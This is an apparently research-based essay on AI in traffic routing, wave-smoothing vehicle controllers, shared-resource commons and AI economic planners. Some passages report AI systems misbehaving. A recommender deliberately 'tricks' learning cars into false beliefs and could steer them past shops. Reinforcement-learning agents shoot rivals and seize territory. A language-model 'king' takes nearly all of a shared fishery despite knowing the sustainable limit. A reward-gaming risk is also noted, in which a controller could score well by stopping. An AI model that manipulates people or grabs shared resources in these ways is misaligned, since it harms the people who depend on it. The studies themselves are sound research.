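At every stage, drivers with the app have shorter trips than those without it, so everyone has a reason to install it. The average trip gets slightly shorter at first, returns to its original length at 1,000 users and ends up 15 minutes longer. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) describes earlier theoretical work on this "informational" version of Braess's paradox. In that work, waste was greatest when every driver knew every route.

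Simulations of real cities show something similar, though the harm is smaller and less regular. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) took morning trips in Florence, Milan and Rome from the GPS records of private cars and requested routes for them from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three settings of TomTom. In a traffic simulator, they raised the share of cars following one service's routes from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The remaining cars took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent what drivers don't know.

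As more cars followed the apps, traffic gathered on fewer roads. In heavy traffic, the cars together used fewer road segments when all of them followed the apps than when none did: 12 to 14 per cent fewer in Florence, 10 to 14 per cent fewer in Rome and 4 to 7 per cent fewer in Milan. Motorways and main roads make up about 6 per cent of these networks, but in Florence their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18 to 36 per cent.

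Whether this raised total emissions depended on the city. In Rome the apps sent cars to main roads that were already busy, and at full adoption four of the six services raised emissions by between 0.5 per cent (TomTom's fastest route) and 9.1 per cent (Bing Maps) compared with no apps. In Milan they sent cars to main roads with spare capacity, and Google Maps and the TomTom settings cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent. Concentrating traffic is therefore not harmful in itself. TomTom's "eco" setting, which is meant to save fuel, followed much the same pattern as the others, because a route that is clean for one car may stop being clean when thousands of drivers get the same advice.

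This study's main weakness is that the simulated apps didn't respond to current traffic. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes based on typical traffic, so a simulated app kept sending cars into a jam that a real one would have detected. They expect live feedback to make the concentration worse, but it could also spread cars out, since an app that detects a jam will send the next drivers somewhere else.

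Live rerouting can also make congestion swing back and forth between routes. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, modelled two parallel highways and an app that keeps directing drivers to whichever is faster. By the time enough drivers have switched, the faster highway has become the slower one, and the app starts sending drivers back. In the model, this can continue indefinitely. They propose controlling how quickly drivers react, for example by changing how often the app updates its suggestions.

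Toso and colleagues also studied two roads, but in their model traffic always settles down. The difference probably comes from how the two models describe the app. Bianchin and Pasqualetti's app shifts drivers gradually, so its advice lags behind the traffic, while in the other model the split between the roads depends only on current travel times. For app users with no habitual preference, the share choosing road 1 is:

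share on road 1 = 1 / (1 + e^((t₁ − t₂)/η))

Here t₁ and t₂ are the travel times and η measures how loosely drivers follow the app. If road 1 is 5 minutes slower, 27 per cent of users still take it when η is 5 minutes, but fewer than 1 per cent do when η is 1 minute.

Traffic can settle into a steady pattern that is still inefficient. Suppose a short road can admit 1,000 cars an hour, a longer one can admit 3,000, and 3,500 cars arrive each hour. If the short road is still quicker when full, the app may keep sending half of the cars there. Then 750 cars an hour join a queue before the fork, even though the longer road has room for them. The app doesn't correct this because it compares travel times on the two roads, and the queue delays cars before they reach either one. Toso and colleagues found that this is most likely when many drivers use the app and follow it closely.

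All of this evidence comes from models and simulations. Cornacchia and colleagues say better evidence is hard to get because a navigation company sees only its own users, and nobody can repeat the same morning's traffic under different conditions. The mechanism is simple enough that apps seem likely to do some harm in some places, but no one knows whether they do net harm in an average city, or how much.

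### Steering cars by what they are told

If information can make drivers worse off, a careful coordinator might be able to use it to make them better off. In standard theory, however, recommendations can't change the equilibrium in a network with a very large number of perfectly rational drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic. A driver who is told to "take the northern route" will find that the link is faster and take it instead.

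Carissimo and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming that drivers are not perfectly rational. They imagine a future in which every car chooses its route by reinforcement learning. The cars use the same Q-learning rule as in the DeepMind experiments, but with a small table of estimates instead of a neural network. The road network is a version of Braess's in which a trip takes 2 units of time if everyone uses the link, and the lowest possible average is 1.5.

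Before each trip, a recommender shows every car a signal, which needn't name a route and could just be a colour. Each car keeps a separate set of estimates for each colour and learns how to respond to it. By choosing which colour each car sees, the recommender also chooses which estimates the car uses.

This gives the recommender influence over the car's route. Suppose a car that sees blue expects the link to cost 1.5 and the northern route to cost 1.7, so it takes the link. The recommender shows it blue only when most other cars are taking the link, so the trip costs 2. With the researchers' learning rate of 0.1, the car's estimate for the link moves a tenth of the way towards 2, to 1.55. After five such trips the estimate is just over 1.70, and the car switches to the northern route.

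The car's estimate for the link is then wrong. When the other cars split evenly between the old routes, the route over the link would take only 1 unit of time, compared with 1.5 for the route the car takes. But the car no longer tries the link, so it doesn't correct the estimate. Carissimo and colleagues describe this as "tricking" the cars.

In simulations with 100 to 900 cars, a recommender with 93 different signals brought traffic very close to the best possible split. With only three signals, traffic did about as well as with no recommender, and random signals gave the worst results. Cars without a recommender did better than in the equilibrium where everyone takes the link, so simple learners may waste less time than perfectly rational drivers.

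There are two serious obstacles to using this on real roads. The recommender in the main experiments knew every car's estimates exactly, which no real company would. The method also relies on the cars being poor learners. The cars gradually stopped exploring at random during the experiment, and a car that kept testing the link occasionally would discover that it was fast. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that their signals could not steer learners that reliably find their best action in the long run. Tolls, by contrast, work better the more carefully a car compares its options, so they should become more useful as routing programs improve, while the signals become less useful.

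The researchers write that their model "should be as alarming as it may be insightful". The method doesn't require the recommender to aim for short trips, and it could just as well steer cars past a particular row of shops.

### Rival planners and obedient users

A coordinator could also be honest and ask some drivers to accept a slower route. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) analyses how well this works when several companies do it at once. Each company has a fixed group of users and recommends routes that minimise their total travel time. Users obey unless they expect another route to save them more than a certain amount, called the tolerance.

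Their example is again a Braess network, but each wide road now has a travel time of 0.75. If drivers choose routes selfishly, half of them use the link and every trip takes 1.5. The lowest possible average is 1.25, which occurs when nobody uses the link. A single driver who then switched to the link would take only 1, so maintaining the best outcome requires everyone to give up a saving of 0.25, a fifth of their travel time, every day.

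With a tolerance of 0.05, the average cost is about 1.43, which is 14.4 per cent above the best possible. The number of companies makes hardly any difference, because users won't put up with much from any of them. It starts to matter when the tolerance rises to 0.25.

| Equal-sized planners | Average cost at a tolerance of 0.25 | Excess over the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | about 1.25 | close to zero |
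| 4 | 1.32 | 5.6% |
| 8 | 1.39 | 11.1% |

These gaps remain even if users will obey any recommendation, because each company counts only the delays to its own users, much as each driver counts only their own delay. With eight equal companies, each bears an eighth of the delay that its cars cause on a crowded road, so it still gains by sending some of them over the link. At equilibrium, a third of all cars use the link when there are eight companies, and a fifth when there are four.

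Wang and Anastasopoulos caution that one small network doesn't show how costs depend on the number of planners in general. They also assume that users can't switch companies. If they could, a company that deliberately gives some of its users slower routes would risk losing them to a rival that doesn't, and this could push the tolerance back towards zero.

A company that owns its cars has less trouble getting them to follow assigned routes. A robotaxi operator can send an empty car by any route it likes, so large automated fleets are closer to the high-tolerance case, in which the main question is how many fleets there are. A city with one fleet could in principle have nearly perfect routing, but it would depend on one company and risk the whole fleet stalling at once.

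### Jams that nobody causes

Drivers can also delay one another without choosing between routes. On a busy motorway, traffic sometimes slows to a crawl and then speeds up again, with no accident, junction or roadworks to cause it. Engineers call these stop-and-go waves or phantom jams. One can start when a driver gets slightly too close to the car in front and brakes a little. The driver behind reacts a moment late and, if there are enough cars on the road, has to brake harder, and so does the next, until someone comes to a stop. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join at the back, so the jam travels backwards along the road.

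Researchers in Japan led by Yuki Sugiyama demonstrated this by asking people to drive in a circle. Waves appeared although the track had no bottleneck and nobody could change lanes. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) shows the same thing in a simulation of 22 cars that only adjust their speed to the car ahead and the gap to it.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese experiment, except that they controlled the speed of one car. They put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long, waited for a stop-and-go wave to appear, and then made the controlled car drive more smoothly.

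The basic idea is to drive at the average speed of the traffic. A car that does this covers the same distance as one that keeps speeding up and braking, and the gap in front of it absorbs the wave. In one run, a program called FollowerStopper held a target speed chosen by an observer and slowed down only when the gap became too small, allowing for how fast the gap was closing. It started to slow down at a gap of 6 metres when it was moving at the same speed as the car ahead, and at 15 metres when it was catching up at 3 metres per second.

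For each run, the results below compare the first period with waves to the best period under control. They cover all the cars on the track.

| What controlled the car's speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper, with a target from an observer | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| A trained driver, with targets from an observer | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| A program that estimated the average speed itself | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

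These are measurements from a device in each car that recorded its fuel use. They show convincingly that one car in about twenty can calm the traffic around it. In the first run, the wave came back when the researchers set the target speed too high, faded when they lowered it, and came back after they switched the program off. That sequence would be hard to explain if the program had no effect on the wave.

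The sizes of the effects are less certain. There were only three runs of seven to ten minutes each, and choosing the best period of each run favours the controller. The researchers had also told the other drivers to close any gaps, so that they wouldn't smooth the waves themselves, and drivers who leave more room would benefit less. The increase in cars per hour is especially doubtful. In the first run, the rate was highest after the researchers switched the program off, at 2,133 cars per hour, compared with 2,085 in the best controlled period. Some of that could be a lasting benefit of the smoother traffic, but the drivers may also have become used to the track.

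The researchers wrote both programs by hand, without machine learning. In the second run, a person controlled the car instead, with instructions to drive at 16 miles an hour unless safety required less. This run achieved about half of the best fuel saving. The main obstacle seems to be finding a driver willing to leave a gap, which helps the cars behind more than the car that leaves it. In this sense, smoothing a traffic wave is a small act of cooperation, and impatience doesn't prevent an automated car from doing it.

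### From the track to Interstate 24

Smoothing traffic waves is harder on a motorway than on a circular track. Other drivers can change lanes and fill the gap, the waves come from traffic far ahead, and no observer stands in the middle to choose the right speed. Researchers preparing for a test on Interstate 24, near Nashville, Tennessee, therefore used reinforcement learning.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such controller. They recorded how real cars moved on the highway and replayed these recordings in a simulator. In training, one controlled car followed a recorded car, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the controlled car. Training then worked as follows:

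1. The controller receives the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, together with suggested speeds for the next kilometre. The suggestions come from traffic data that are about three minutes old.
2. A neural network chooses how hard to accelerate or brake.
3. A fixed safety rule overrides the network and brakes hard if a cautious estimate puts a collision less than six seconds away. Another rule makes the car speed up if the gap becomes too large.
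4. The reward falls with the fuel that the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it burn, with abrupt changes of speed, and with gaps that are too small or too large.

The penalty for large gaps is necessary because a controller rewarded only for saving fuel could score very well by stopping. The fuel used by the cars behind is the externality, and including it in the reward serves the same purpose as the toll on the narrow road.

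The researchers then tested the controller on six other recordings, with 200 simulated cars. When they controlled 4 per cent of the cars and allowed lane changes, the average distance per gallon rose by between 6 and 15 per cent. With 10 per cent of the cars controlled and no lane changes, it rose by 29 per cent on the recording with the worst waves. Lichtlé and colleagues describe the 15 per cent result as a 15 per cent cut in energy use, but a car that goes 15.4 per cent further on each gallon uses about 13 per cent less fuel. The controller also reduced the flow of traffic by 5 per cent in that case, because it left larger gaps.

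All of these savings are simulated, and they depend on how the simulated human drivers behave. The researchers chose the drivers' settings so that waves would grow at speeds below about 65 kilometres an hour. Real drivers do produce waves, but if theirs are weaker than the simulated ones, there will be less fuel to save. The controller improved fuel economy by 6 per cent even on a recording in which traffic flowed mostly freely, which is a little suspicious.

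In November 2022, researchers drove 100 cars with automated speed control in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 over five morning rush hours. Some controllers used hand-written models of traffic and others used reinforcement learning. Piccoli describes the test as the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway and stresses that it proved feasible.

The highway test usefully showed that controllers from a simulator can drive among people who have never heard of the experiment, but it didn't establish that those people saved any fuel. On the track, researchers could measure every car and switch the controller on and off while everything else stayed the same. Highway traffic changes from one morning to the next, so nobody knows what the waves would have looked like without the 100 cars. To match the 4 per cent share used in the simulations, those cars would also have had to travel among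 no more than 2,400 others. Any effect on surrounding traffic is therefore unproven, and the 15 per cent figure is a simulation result, not a measurement from Tennessee.

### Speed limits that learn

The cars in these experiments influence only the drivers behind them. A road authority can slow all the drivers approaching a jam by lowering the speed limit on electronic signs. But signs are expensive and fixed in place, as Stern and colleagues point out, so the authority can usually influence traffic at only a limited number of points. It also has to decide what speed each sign should show as conditions change, and coordinate the signs with one another.

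Researchers have used multi-agent reinforcement learning to coordinate variable speed limit signs. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the system's use outside simulation. Because the signs all belong to one authority and serve one goal, there is no incentive to free-ride, and they are much easier to manage than competing route planners.

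The follow-up study, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), uses data from a 4.2-mile stretch of Interstate 24 where 276 cameras on tall poles record the paths of individual vehicles. The researchers used these records to assess, from the driver's perspective, how well the signs warned drivers in advance.

Advance warning is worth measuring because a driver who has already slowed down is less likely to hit the end of a queue. But it is a different benefit from the shorter trips and lower fuel use predicted in congestion theory, and achieving one wouldn't demonstrate the other. Without enforcement, a speed limit also doesn't change a driver's payoffs. A learned speed limit is then only a recommendation and, like a route planner's advice, depends on drivers' willingness to follow it.

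## Shared natural resources

If boats overfish a fishing ground this year, there will be fewer fish next year, whereas a road that fills up in the morning is empty again by night. People who share a fishing ground therefore affect each other's future as well as their present. Economists call a fishing ground a common-pool resource. *Sustainability is possible despite greed* explains that one person's harvest from such a resource reduces its value for everyone else, and that access is difficult to control. The resource has a stock, such as the fish in the sea, and a flow, such as the young fish that the stock adds each year. People can live off the flow indefinitely if they leave enough of the stock.

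### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

In his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds a cow gets its full value but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding cows until the grass is gone. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all" and saw two ways to prevent this, private ownership and rules backed by force.

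The political scientist Elinor Ostrom went looking for real commons and found many that people had looked after for generations. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 let farmers send only as many cows to the shared alpine meadow as they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this by looking at a farmer's hay. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Other commons in the book failed. Ostrom compared the cases and drew out eight features that the lasting ones tended to share:

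1. Clear boundaries to the resource and to the group that may use it.
2. Rules that suit local conditions.
3. A say for most users in changing the rules.
4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes.
7. A government that lets the users organise themselves.
8. Several layers of organisation where the resource is large.

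Hardin and Ostrom described different situations. Anyone could graze cows on Hardin's pasture, and his herders never spoke to each other. Ostrom's villagers knew who belonged, talked often and could punish cheats. Her cases show that ruin isn't inevitable, but we can't use them to estimate how often commons succeed, because she picked well-documented ones and most were small enough for people to watch one another.

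### What a shared fishery loses

A calculation shows how much users of a shared resource can lose when they don't cooperate. Suppose a fishing ground can hold 100,000 tonnes of fish. The stock, S tonnes, grows by S × (1 − S/100,000) tonnes a year, a pattern called logistic growth. Growth is zero when the fishing ground is empty or full and greatest when it is half full. Each boat catches 1 per cent of the stock a year, costs $200,000 a year to run, and sells its catch for $1,000 a tonne.

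1. In a steady state, the catch equals the growth. With E boats, this means 0.01 × E × S = S × (1 − S/100,000), so S = 100,000 − 1,000E. Each extra boat permanently lowers the stock by 1,000 tonnes.
2. One boat catches 1 per cent of that stock, or 1,000 − 10E tonnes. After costs, it earns 800 − 10E thousand dollars.
3. A single owner of the whole fishery would earn E × (800 − 10E) thousand dollars. This is highest with 40 boats, which earn $16 million.
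4. Now suppose there are several owners. One who has e boats, while the others have F between them, earns e × (800 − 10e − 10F). This is highest when 2e + F = 80. The owner allows for the smaller catches of their own boats but ignores the smaller catches of everyone else's.
5. If all n owners are alike, F is (n − 1) × e, so each owner has 80/(n + 1) boats.
6. Each boat then earns 800/(n + 1) thousand dollars, and the whole fleet earns 64,000n/(n + 1)² thousand. Dividing by the single owner's 16,000 gives the share of the possible profit that survives, which is 4n/(n + 1)².

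| Owners | Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Yearly profit | Share of possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60,000 | 24,000 | $16.0m | 100% |
| 4 | 64 | 36,000 | 23,040 | $10.2m | 64% |
| 9 | 72 | 28,000 | 20,160 | $5.8m | 36% |
| Unlimited | 80 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 0% |

The prices and costs cancel out in the last step, so the shares would be the same for any fishery of this kind. Four owners together catch only 4 per cent less than a single owner would, so shoppers might not notice a difference. Most of the lost profit is spent on 24 unnecessary boats.

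The last row shows the economist H. Scott Gordon's 1954 result that competition in an open fishery eliminates the whole surplus, as recounted in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). This is milder than Hardin's ruin, because boats stop coming when fish become too scarce to pay for the trip. Cheaper fishing weakens that protection. If a boat cost $100,000 to run, an open fishery would attract 90 boats and leave only 10,000 tonnes of fish, and the owners would still earn nothing.

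The calculation leaves out what Ostrom's villagers did, such as talking to and punishing each other. It also assumes that each owner chooses a fleet once and never changes it. In the dynamic model in *Draining the Energy Commons*, users who don't cooperate still sustain their shared reserve if they care enough about the future; otherwise, they drain it.

### Learning agents that shut each other out

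Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind studied what self-interested learners would do in a commons where they couldn't meet to agree on rules. They put twelve agents in a simulated orchard much like the later game Harvest. At each step, an apple had a 10 per cent chance of growing back if more than four others remained nearby, a 1 per cent chance if there were one or two, and no chance if there were none. Agents could also fire a beam that removed a rival for 25 steps.

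A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. The twelve agents went through three phases. For about the first 900 rounds they wandered and picked what they came across, and the orchard stayed healthy. Then they became good at picking and stripped the orchard about halfway through each round. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about round 1,500 they learned to shoot each other. Some agents were then always out of the game, so fewer were picking at any one time, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

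In another version, only one agent had the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the trees there productive and collected more than the others, which ruined the rest of the orchard. When the researchers added walls that made territories easier to guard, incomes became more unequal. On a map with one especially rich corner, the first agent to learn how to guard a territory stayed ahead for good.

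This fits the calculation, in which a single owner preserves the stock. It also resembles some real lobster fisheries, where fishers defend territories. But the agents had no way to reach the kind of agreement Ostrom studied, so the experiment can't show that exclusion works better than negotiation. It shows that a manager who watches only the stock could mistake a takeover for a success.

### Language models around one lake

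*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models negotiate over a shared resource. In one version, five copies of a model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit, but if fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the fish never recover. Starting from a full lake, each agent can take 10 tonnes every month indefinitely, or 20 tonnes once. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture and a polluted river.

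Most of the 15 models failed to keep the resource alive. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent and GPT-4-turbo with 40 per cent. Many of the others emptied the lake in the first month. Among the four best models, stopping the agents from talking raised overuse by 22 per cent. Adding a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33 per cent.

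The most effective help was a sentence telling agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. It lengthened survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as moral reasoning based on asking "what if everybody did that?" However, the sentence also gave the exact sustainable limit, so some of the benefit may have come from agents not having to calculate it. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues confirmed that large models could manage without the hint and small ones could not. They also found that strong models could lead weaker ones in the same group to behave more sustainably.

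Three studies changed who holds power over the resource. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) let agents vote each round for a leader with a fishing plan. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) let one agent, the "king", choose last and take as much as it liked. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved.

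| Change to the game | Models | Runs that lasted, without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | GPT-4o | 0% | 63% |
| King | Average of six | 90% | 23% |
| Laws, with enough fish for all | Average of eight | 52.5% | 75% |
| Laws, with too few fish for all | Average of eight | 0% | 2.5% |

The rows aren't comparable. Borah's agents also earn a share of what they leave in the pool, which makes restraint more attractive, and Rehm counts only runs in which nobody starved.

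Part of the gain from elections may come from adding considerate agents, because Faulkner and colleagues gave the candidates personalities, some of them considerate, while the groups without leaders had only neutral members. A permanent considerate leader did better than elected ones, with 90 per cent of runs surviving, but a permanent competitive leader usually destroyed the resource in the first round. Elections seem to have helped mainly by protecting groups from bad leaders.

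The king's effect is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o-mini answered every test question about sustainable harvests correctly, yet as king it took 96 per cent of what the others had left and ended the game in the first round. That is hard to attribute to poor foresight, which Piatti and colleagues had blamed for most failures. Unequal power also damaged cooperation among human players in the 2011 laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker from which Borah copied the design.

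In Rehm's experiment, the improvement with plentiful fish could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. When fish were scarce, agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, then voted the proposal down. When Rehm put one such law to repeated votes, it passed 8 per cent of the time if the ballot named the member to be expelled and 55 per cent if the expulsion would happen later. Two other changes each raised survival to 27.5 per cent. A planner who compared only survival rates would rank them equally, but the outcomes differed. One gave the agents a reserve of 100 units to share out, and all five members survived in ten of its eleven successes. The other let the agents reason at greater length, and all eleven of its successes involved removing someone.

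All of these agents knew how many fish there were. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues hid the rules of an orchard, and even much newer models failed to keep the orchard alive.

### Negotiating over the climate

The atmosphere is the largest commons, and no government can stop another from using it. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduces RICE-N, a model for studying how countries might agree to protect the atmosphere. RICE-N extends the economist William Nordhaus's simulation of the world economy and climate, using reinforcement learning to train one agent for each region.

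In each step, which represents about five years, the regions negotiate, and then each decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to trade and which tariffs to charge. Emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces every region's output. Each region's reward comes from its own consumption. A region that cuts emissions gives up some of that consumption but receives only part of the benefit, because reduced warming helps every region.

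The negotiating rules are the part that researchers can redesign, and the team held a competition to find better ones. For example, *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (Dai, 2023) used a version with 27 regions and proposed negotiating through existing trade groups.

In the basic version of RICE-N, a region that accepts a 20 per cent cut can't choose a smaller one afterwards, because the software removes those options. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since no world authority could do the same. They suggest letting regions see who broke a promise and learn to punish that region, perhaps with tariffs. An agreement that works only in the basic version doesn't address the main difficulty of climate policy, which is getting governments to keep their promises. The regions are also fictitious, although the researchers fitted the model to real data,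 so RICE-N is better suited to comparing negotiating rules than to predicting what any government will do.

### A rule for sharing, tested on people

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that simulated agents can help real people manage a commons. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, had earlier trained AI to redistribute money in ways that people would vote for. In this study, they aimed to keep a shared pool of resources from running out.

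Four players share a pool of up to 200 flowers. In each round, a manager divides flowers among the players. Each player keeps some as earnings and returns the rest, which grow by 40 per cent before going back into the pool. If the manager hands out all 200 and the players return 143, the pool grows back to 200, so the group can earn 57 flowers every round. But each player is tempted to keep more and let the others refill the pool. Players can't talk to or punish one another, so keeping the pool full depends on how the manager divides the flowers.

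Koster and colleagues first tried simple managers that followed this rule:

player's allocation = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player's share of the last round's returns)

Here R is the size of the pool and w is a number between 0 and 1. With w at 1, everyone gets an equal amount, which rewards free-riders. Setting w to 0 punishes free-riding by giving players flowers in proportion to what they returned, but a player who returns nothing even once gets nothing, so they have nothing to return later and are permanently excluded.

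They then trained an AI manager:

1. They recorded 537 games in which people played under various managers.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people. Each network took in the latest offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool, and predicted how much a person would give back.
3. They let another network manage games among these virtual players, and used reinforcement learning to raise the players' total earnings.
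4. They tested the trained manager on new groups of people.

The first test had 40 groups for each manager and lasted 40 rounds. The Gini coefficient in the last column measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns nearly everything.

| Manager | Pools that lasted | All four players still active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
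| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional (w = 0) | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | more than half of the pools that lasted | just over 0.2 |

The low inequality in the first two rows mostly reflects shared poverty. Koster and colleagues report that total earnings were about 150 per cent higher under the AI manager than under the proportional manager, the best of the simple ones. The AI sustained slightly more pools than the proportional manager and had a larger lead in the number of people it kept in the game.

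The researchers examined the AI's decisions and found that it favoured players who returned a lot when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. It typically cut off free-riders for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer, which gave them something to return.

From this they wrote a rule that people could read, using the same formula but letting w depend on the pool:

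w = (R/200)²²

With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 flowers w is about 0.32, at 180 about 0.10, and at 160 less than 0.01. The manager therefore rewards contributors until the pool is almost full, then shares with everyone again. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI, with less inequality. In a third, they earned more under a retrained AI, again with more inequality, but they preferred the rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers had explained the rule to players but told them only the AI's general aim.

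In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained AI and fell under the proportional manager, so the effect doesn't depend on people being new to the game. The effects of many weaker interventions fade. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) found that giving people a considerate default harvest in another commons game reduced what they took only temporarily.

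These results are stronger support than the orchard or the lake for the third premise of the 2017 argument, that interventions tested on simulated agents carry over to the real system. This is because the virtual players imitated people who had played the same game. But a fisheries ministry can't watch its fleet respond to hundreds of quota systems before choosing one. The manager in the game also controls every flower, whereas real fishers can take fish that nobody allocated to them. And because the players couldn't communicate, the study doesn't show that an AI manager would do better than people who make their own rules, as Ostrom's villagers did.

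### Quotas, reserves and patrols

Fisheries scientists tested policies in simulations long before 2017, but they mostly simulate the fish. They simulate many versions of a fish stock, with different assumptions about how fast it grows and how accurately surveys measure it, and look for a quota rule that works acceptably in all of them. The commission that manages Atlantic bluefin tuna adopted such a rule in 2022.

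Reinforcement learning can search for these rules automatically. In *Deep reinforcement learning for conservation decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2022) trained a program to set quotas in a simulated fishery whose best policy was already known. The program came close to that policy, which is a useful check on the method, though only in simulation.

Conservation planners face a similar problem when they choose which land to protect first on a limited budget. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, trained a program called CAPTAIN on simulated ecosystems and applied it to records of Madagascar's native trees. It outperformed Marxan, a widely used planning program. That benefit is a calculation, because nobody has protected the land according to each plan and counted the surviving species.

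AI has been tested more directly in monitoring, the fourth item on Ostrom's list. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2020) used past patrol records to predict where poachers would set snares. In field tests in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers found more signs of poaching where the program had predicted a high risk. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to find ships in satellite images and estimated that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels don't appear in public tracking systems. Neither result shows that animal or fish populations grew. But a quota is hard to enforce if most of the boats can't be tracked, so better monitoring may help more than a better-designed quota.

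### Why ecosystems are harder to manage than roads

Simulated fishers usually have much better information about fish stocks than real fishery managers do. In the simulated fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the agents see the exact population every round and receive warnings when it falls below 40 and 20 per cent of the maximum. Real managers cannot count the fish, so they estimate the stock from surveys and catches, and catches can mislead them. Off Newfoundland in the 1980s, boats kept catching plenty of cod as the remaining fish gathered in fewer places, and scientists overestimated how many were left.

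Delays make such mistakes hard to correct. On the circular track, researchers could switch the controlled car off and see the traffic wave return within minutes. Fish take years to mature, so a manager may wait years to learn whether a quota was too high, and by then the water temperature or the number of predators may also have changed. Managers in Newfoundland also have no identical fishery where they could test a different quota.

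A threshold can turn a small error into a permanent loss. Suppose the fishery in the calculation can't recover once its stock falls below 30,000 tonnes, and nobody knows this. Four owners would reduce the stock to 36,000 tonnes, which is safe, but nine would fish it down towards 28,000 tonnes and lose the fishery. Without the threshold, the nine would have kept 36 per cent of the possible profit. Canada closed its Newfoundland cod fishery in 1992, planning to reopen it after two years, and did not formally end the closure until 2024.

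## AI planners that set taxes and rules, and whether simulated results carry over

A finance ministry has the same problem as the fishery managers in Newfoundland, because it has no identical country on which to test a new income tax. Economists have mostly relied on theory and records of past taxes. Since 2020, several teams have instead had an AI planner search for good taxes or rules by trying very large numbers of them on simulated people. Their work tests the third premise of the 2017 argument, that interventions tested on simulated agents carry over to real systems.

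### Learning rules and responses together

A parent uses mechanism design when they let one child cut the cake and the other pick the first slice, and so does a city when it puts a toll on a crowded road. Designing such rules is difficult mainly because people respond to them.

Suppose each worker earns $10 an hour and works 40 × (1 − t) hours a week when the tax rate is t. Weekly revenue per worker is then 400 × t × (1 − t) dollars, which peaks at $100 when the rate is 50 per cent. A minister trying to maximise revenue who assumed that everyone would keep working 40 hours would set a rate of 100 per cent, expecting $400 a week from each worker, and would collect nothing.

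Nobody knows the formula for how people in a real economy respond to rules. Computer scientists can instead treat mechanism design as a learning problem with two levels. At the lower level, simulated agents learn what works best for them under the current rules. At the upper level, a planner learns which rules r maximise W(r, b(r)), where b(r) is the behaviour that agents learn under those rules and W is the planner's score for the outcome.

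The planner and the agents easily disrupt each other's learning. A good tax can look bad because the agents haven't yet adapted to it, and the agents may spend a long time adapting to a tax that the planner is about to drop.

### The AI Economist

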